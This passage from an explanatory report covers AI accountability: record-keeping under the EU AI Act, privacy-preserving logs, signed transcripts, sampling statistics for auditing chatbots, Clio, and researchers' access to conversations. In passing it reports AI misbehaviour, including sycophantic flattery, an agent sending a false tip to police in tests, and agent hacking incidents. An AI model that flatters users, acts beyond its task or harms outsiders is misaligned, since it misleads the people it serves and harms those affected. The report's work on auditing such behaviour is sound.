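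It is less clear whether these rules cover a general assistant. Much depends on its "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). Suppose a manager pastes 40 CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but OpenAI could argue that it provides a general assistant and not a recruitment tool. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants could hardly argue this. It is harder to decide when an assistant's advertising presents hiring as one of its many uses.

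The amended Act also gives generative and agentic AI their own codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, which implies that some of these systems can be high-risk. Marta's gardening advice and Grace's booking would almost certainly fall outside the logging rules.

Even where the rules apply, they don't clearly require the minimum record. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A recruitment agent's log might contain every score the agent gave but not the memory text that influenced the scores.

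Technical standards could fill this gap, but the main ones are unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. The European standard meant to support Article 12 is at an earlier stage, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave companies about six months before the first logging duties apply.

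The format used for Grace's record is also only a draft. Its authors submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and they revised it in August. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the authors renew it.

### Privacy and the cost of a complete record

Complete logs would contain much of people's private lives, which is the strongest objection to keeping them. A record that explains why a chatbot warned Ana against ibuprofen has to include her kidney complaint. An agent's log may also contain emails from people who never agreed to use an AI system. Courts could demand such records, as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI has shown, and thieves could steal them. If Marta deletes a false memory, a copy may survive in the log of every answer it influenced.

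#### Short retention

Keeping logs for only a short time limits all these risks. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend that developers similarly keep full logs for a fixed period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. Agents that can spend money or help with financial decisions might justify a longer period from the start.

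A 30-day limit on keeping logs can destroy the record of a fault before anyone finds it. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days and one of its hacking incidents after about seven months, so such a limit would have destroyed both records. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have preserved the record of the tip, and the 12 months that Birkholz and colleagues recommend would have preserved both. These incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests, where customers' privacy was not at stake, but a fault in a customer's conversation can go unnoticed just as long.

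A button that preserved the record whenever a user complained would help Marta but not Leo, who was happy with his flattering answer. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so there may be no record to preserve.

#### Access by tier

A developer could keep a full record without letting everyone read it. One possible division is as follows:

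| Who | What they could see | What they would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The full context and record of their own answers and runs | Whether other users get the same treatment |
| An accredited auditor | Full records of serious incidents, and redacted records from many users | Whether the developer has supplied all the relevant records |
| The public | The model version, the fault, the number of people affected and the fix | The auditor's reading of the private evidence |

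This would protect privacy better than publication, but it would give up the public scrutiny that exposed GPT-4o's flattery. The choice of auditors would also matter, because an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to criticize it. Auditors could also misuse their access, so Birkholz and colleagues call for a log of who reads the logs. Developers would probably object to showing users the full context, because it includes system prompts they keep secret.

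The table also leaves out people who don't use an agent but are affected by it, such as the Philadelphia police. One remedy is for agents to leave a receipt wherever they act. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft, proposes short signed statements of who made a decision and when, which tool or resource they used, and whether the rules allowed it. If the tip had carried a receipt, the police could have learned that it came from an AI agent and whom to ask about it. But this works only if the website has somewhere to put the receipt and someone there reads it.

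#### Redaction

Redaction removes private details before anyone else reads a record. It works well when the details are unrelated to the fault. An investigator doesn't need Grace's surname or phone number to see that the note left out the broken lift. But in a personalized answer, the private detail may be the cause of the fault. If the developer replaces Ana's kidney complaint with "a health condition", an auditor can no longer tell whether the warning was right.

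Careful substitutions can preserve more of the record. Replacing Manchester and Melbourne with "a city in northern England" and "a city in southern Australia" would keep the mistake about the seasons visible. But someone has to choose the substitutions for each record, and the model may answer differently when rerun with the new wording. A combination of details, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, can also identify a person even without a name.

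#### Signed transcripts

When Marta posted her answer, Tom could reasonably suspect that she had faked it. A digital signature would settle this. The developer signs the record with a secret key when the software creates it, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since.

An ordinary signature would stop Marta from hiding anything, because removing even one word makes the check fail. A well-known solution is to sign a list of fingerprints instead of the text. For each entry eᵢ, the software chooses a random number rᵢ and calculates:

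hᵢ = H(rᵢ, eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to produce from a different text. The developer signs the list h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Marta can then publish the question, the answer and the line about Melbourne with their random numbers, and give only the codes for the other entries. Tom can check the entries he sees and count how many she has withheld. If the codes were made without random numbers, he could guess a hidden entry, such as "Marta has diabetes", and check whether its code matched.

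A signature shows that the developer issued the record, but not that the record is complete. A developer could sign a log that omits an embarrassing instruction. Birkholz and colleagues therefore want records to come with evidence about the system that made them. They warn in their August version that an attack at any stage between recording and the final decision could still compromise a record. Marta could also mislead people by withholding an entry in which she told ChatGPT she was moving to Australia.

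Signatures also make conversations much harder to disown. If someone steals a signed conversation about an affair, the victim will find it hard to convince people it is a forgery. Users should therefore be able to choose whether to get a signed copy.

If they do, the developer could delete its log after 30 days while the user keeps a copy that others can verify years later. Marta could then prove what ChatGPT had told her without OpenAI storing her conversations indefinitely. But records scattered across millions of personal devices are little help in finding a fault that nobody has noticed, because no one can search them all.

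## Sampling: how outsiders could measure behaviour they cannot see

A random sample of conversations can reveal a fault that no user has reported and show how common it is, as long as the sample is big enough and whoever reads it can recognize the fault.

### How big the sample has to be

Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in a fraction p of its conversations. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. An auditor who reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no case can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

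Measuring how often a harm occurs takes many more conversations than finding a single case. With k cases, the margin of error is about 2/√k of the estimate, so an auditor needs 100 cases to get within 20 per cent. For a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, that means a million conversations. Comparisons between groups also need large samples. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 for men and 2 in 10,000 for women, the auditor needs about 235,000 conversations from each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

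These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but one false memory can spoil many answers to the same person. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if a user's conversations resemble each other no more than they resemble a stranger's, and 1 if they are all alike. If the auditor takes m conversations from each user, the effective size of the sample shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

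design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2 between the same user's conversations, the design effect is 4.8, so 10,000 conversations are only as informative as about 2,080 independent ones. An auditor who found no case of a fault among them could rule out rates above about 1 in 700, compared with 1 in 3,300 if all 10,000 were independent. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true correlation would vary from fault to fault. Taking one conversation from each of 10,000 users avoids the problem, but it can't show how a chatbot's treatment of one person changes over months.

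An auditor should sample whole agent runs, including the logs of any sub-agents, rather than individual steps, even if that means sampling fewer runs. If one step in a 500-step run is decisive, a random sample of ten steps has only a 2 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the reader may not recognize it without seeing another step. For example, the note that Grace's agent wrote about Mill Hall looks wrong only when compared with the hall's web page, and the chance that ten steps sampled from a 500-step run include two such steps is about 1 in 2,800.

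### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of real users who ask set questions | How answers vary with people's real memories and settings | Rare faults, or faults in questions that nobody thought to set |
| Simulated users | Whether a chosen trait changes the answer | How large the effect is for real people |
| Donated logs | What people really ask, and how their chats develop over months | What happens to people who don't donate |
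| Paired answers with memory on and off | Whether memory caused a difference | Whether the memory was true |
| Random samples that a model reads inside the company | How common a defined fault is among all users | Faults that the model misses |

Panels and donated logs depend on volunteers, so they tend to be small. The field study described earlier had 400 users per chatbot, so it could reliably catch only faults that affected more than about 1 user in 130. The 2,050 saved memories came from 80 donors, and a group that size has only an 8 per cent chance of including anyone affected by a fault that occurs in 1 user in 1,000. Donors are also unlikely to be typical, because someone embarrassed by a long conversation about a delusion has good reason to keep it private.

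Outsiders can simulate users instead of recruiting volunteers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) used generated questions to test Rufus, Amazon's customer service chatbot. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in English dialects whose speakers often face discrimination, and typing errors widened the gap. The method only requires sending questions to the chatbot, so even an individual user could apply it.

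It is hard to make two simulated users differ in only one respect. Harvey and colleagues examined an older collection of paired tweets, in which paid workers had rewritten African American English as standard American English. The workers were also instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. In over 10 per cent of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A chatbot that responded more coldly to the originals might be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

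### Testing one memory at a time

Switching a memory on and off gets closer to the cause of a fault. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that decides which memories an assistant should store. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant that will suit a vegetarian colleague. The assistant records that the user is vegetarian and three weeks later refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday.

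ConMem tries to predict such trouble. For each possible memory, a model writes three questions: one the memory should help with, one it should not affect, and one in which something has changed, so relying on the memory could be a mistake. The model answers each question with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

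The software then averages three scores. For example, a memory that helps with the first question (+1), intrudes on the second (−0.5) and does harm on the third (−1.5) would score (1 − 0.5 − 1.5)/3 ≈ −0.33, and ConMem would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ConMem filter on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth keeping or not, although a model had generated the conversations around them. ConMem agreed with the users 75 per cent of the time, which is barely better than storing everything, because users wanted to keep 72 per cent of the memories. It rejected only 39 per cent of the memories they didn't want, and only 13 per cent of those whose problem was that the assistant would apply them in the wrong context.

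Auditors could still use the method by putting the same three kinds of question to a live chatbot. The judge of causes was essential, because without it the software treated any difference in quality between two answers as an effect of the memory, and agreement with users fell to 55 per cent. An auditor would also need several answers of each kind, and questions good enough to expose the fault. When ConMem wrongly kept a memory, the third question had usually failed to reveal any danger.

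### Letting a model read a random sample

None of these methods can cover a million ordinary conversations, but the developer can. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which a model reads conversations so that staff don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. The model describes each conversation briefly, leaving out private details.
2. Other software groups similar descriptions together.
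3. The model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and the model removes any summary that still reveals private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490.

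Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. It found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. To find such cases, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorized staff trace results to accounts. With these protections on, a fault that affected only ten people might not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that something never happens. Its privacy protections may also be imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how to extract private information from its output.

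#### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

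A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47 per cent chance of seeing no such case. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people don't always return to tell the chatbot what happened.

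About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An auditor could therefore find more cases by sampling personal subjects more heavily, and then weight the results to match normal use.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs also showed no regret. This somewhat supports the argument that people are unlikely to report errors they find agreeable.

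The exact rates deserve some caution. More than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that always gave the grade "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. False alarms could matter even more. If 1,000 conversations in a million are severe and the model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, about half of its flags will be wrong.

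For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow one user's beliefs over several weeks. Outsiders can't repeat the study, because they don't have the conversations.

### Why a test through the API is not enough

Outsiders can at least test a model through its API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a Stanford study by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (September 2026), measured how well such tests represent the products people use. Between March and May, the researchers put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both through the API and on the chat websites. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six covering general abilities and the others covering social bias, sycophancy and the reliability of the model's knowledge.

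To exclude other explanations, the researchers created new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and opened a new chat for every question. They disabled web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, and repeated the whole test five times.

All seven models scored higher through the API than on their websites, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. By comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when the researchers tested both through the API. The models were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent on the websites.

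The gaps on some tests are much larger than the averages. In the sycophancy test, the chatbot is given an account of a quarrel from one person's point of view, then another with the roles reversed. The test measures how often the chatbot sides with the person telling the story both times, as it did with Leo and Nina. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 points more often on the website than through the API, so an auditor who used the API would have badly underestimated the problem.

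Testing through the API rather than the website could change which model scored higher. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 92.4 per cent to 87.3 through the API but lost by 88.3 to 89.0 on the website. Across the nine benchmarks, the API and website rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the websites. Adding publicly circulating copies of the hidden system prompts made its answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the average absolute difference in scores barely changed, falling from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and a similar setting had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. The remaining gap could come from other software in the product, or from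 the websites using slightly different versions of the models. The researchers could not rule out the second explanation because the companies don't reveal which version produces each reply.

The study covers one subscription type per company and uses short test questions, and all three companies have since released newer models. But it gives a strong reason to treat API results as evidence about the API only. Subtracting 3.4 points would not correct them, because the gap varies so much from test to test. In the audit of conversations about delusions, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API. These gaps appeared with personalization off, so any effect of memory would be additional.

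Auditors should therefore measure how common a fault is in the product itself. They can still use the API to test possible causes, if they then check the results on the website. But website tests are slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace 30,000 questions would take 25 days. A company's terms of use may also forbid automated testing. Developers could solve both problems by giving auditors fast test accounts that run the full product, with memories the auditor can set.

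### Getting access to real conversations

#### The New York Times lawsuit

Courts can force a company to hand over conversations. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), the newspapers first asked for 120 million chat logs, later reduced to 20 million. The court ordered OpenAI to produce these, and the company delivered them in December 2025.

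The smaller number would hardly matter to an auditor. Twenty million random conversations would contain about 2,000 cases of a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000, enough to measure its rate to within about 4 per cent. The quality of the sample matters far more. Darth Sahara (2026) reports for a Russian technology site, in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, that the newspapers allege OpenAI made the data unfit for analysis. Сизов adds that they accuse the company of replacing millions of logs in the sample. If that is true, the sample may no longer be random, and its size would not correct for that.

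In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to penalize OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described both sides as still waiting for a ruling on 2 November. Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit gives the logs to the parties for the purposes of their claim, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to study medical advice.

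#### Europe's Digital Services Act

European law offers researchers a more regular route. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the class of "very large online search engines", which have extra duties under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet them, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In early December 2026, the designation was in force, but researchers could not yet use the new rights that come with it.

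*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two kinds of access that Article 40 of the Act provides. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. This works for social media posts but provides little data on a chatbot whose conversations are mostly private. Even on social media, researchers faced inconsistent forms, delays and poor data in the first year, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin.

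Article 40(4) is more promising because it covers non-public data, which the Weizenbaum Institute takes to include personalized recommendation histories and internal documents. A national regulator must first approve the researchers. According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study risks to society that the Act recognizes, and publish their results free of charge. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

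It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rights will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation concerns its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a narrower reading from Politico, under which the Act would cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Memory and flattery are more likely to affect the answers in such a conversation, so the narrower reading would exclude much of what researchers most need to see.

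The Act also requires yearly independent audits. But Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies choose the auditors themselves.

### A design for a yearly public audit

A better audit would combine several methods, with an auditor chosen by a regulator. The sample sizes for one large chatbot might look like this:

| Part | Sample | What it could measure |
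|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 1 million users, one conversation each | The rate of a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, to within about 20 per cent |
| Agent runs | 3,000 complete runs | Whether a serious fault occurs in more than about 1 run in 1,000 |
| Panel | 1,000 users, 10 questions each | The rate of a fault in 5 per cent of answers, to within about 0.7 points |
| Check for missing records | 300 conversations saved by different panel members | Whether the company has left out 1 per cent or more of its records |

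To measure faults in real conversations, the auditor draws users at random and runs a model on the company's own servers to check their conversations for faults on a published list. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a fault, and the model catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. People then have about 1,090 conversations to check. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every flagged conversation, that takes about 730 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. Since heavy users have more conversations, the auditor also has to weight the results by how much each person uses the chatbot, which widens the margin of error somewhat.

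A random sample of 3,000 agent runs is too small to detect very rare events reliably. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents found three in about 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, the sample would have only a 6 per cent chance of including one. The auditor should therefore also search all the logs for warning signs, such as contact with websites that the task did not require.

Each panel member asks every question four times on the chatbot's website, twice with personalization and twice without. If personalization makes no difference, two answers from different settings should match about as often as two from the same setting. With a correlation of 0.2 between one member's results, the 10,000 user-question pairs are equivalent to about 3,570 independent ones. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 2 percentage points between two equal halves of the panel, such as men and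 women.

To find missing records, the auditor checks whether the company's full list of conversations includes the 300 that panel members saved. If the company had left out 1 per cent of all conversations at random, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 was missing. The company must not know who is on the panel, or it could make sure that those records were complete. The auditor can also compare the wording of the two copies to find out whether anyone has altered the logs.

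Even if reading a conversation carefully cost 100 times as much as producing one of Clio's short descriptions, reading a million would cost about $49,000. That is a large sum, but a company of OpenAI's size could afford it. The auditor could publish the rates, margins of error and panel questions without releasing anyone's conversations.

The audit is weakest on the roughly 999,000 conversations that the model does not flag. If people read 3,000 of these and found no fault, there could still be up to about 1,000 missed cases by the rule of three, 11 times as many as the audit found. To rule out more than 100, they would have to read about 30,000.

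The auditor could instead plant conversations with known faults and count how many the model catches. If it caught 270 out of 300, its true detection rate for faults like those would probably be between 86 and 93 per cent. But auditors can plant only faults they have thought of. Also, if many reasonable answers shared a slight bias, neither the model nor a human reader would have a reason to flag any one of them.
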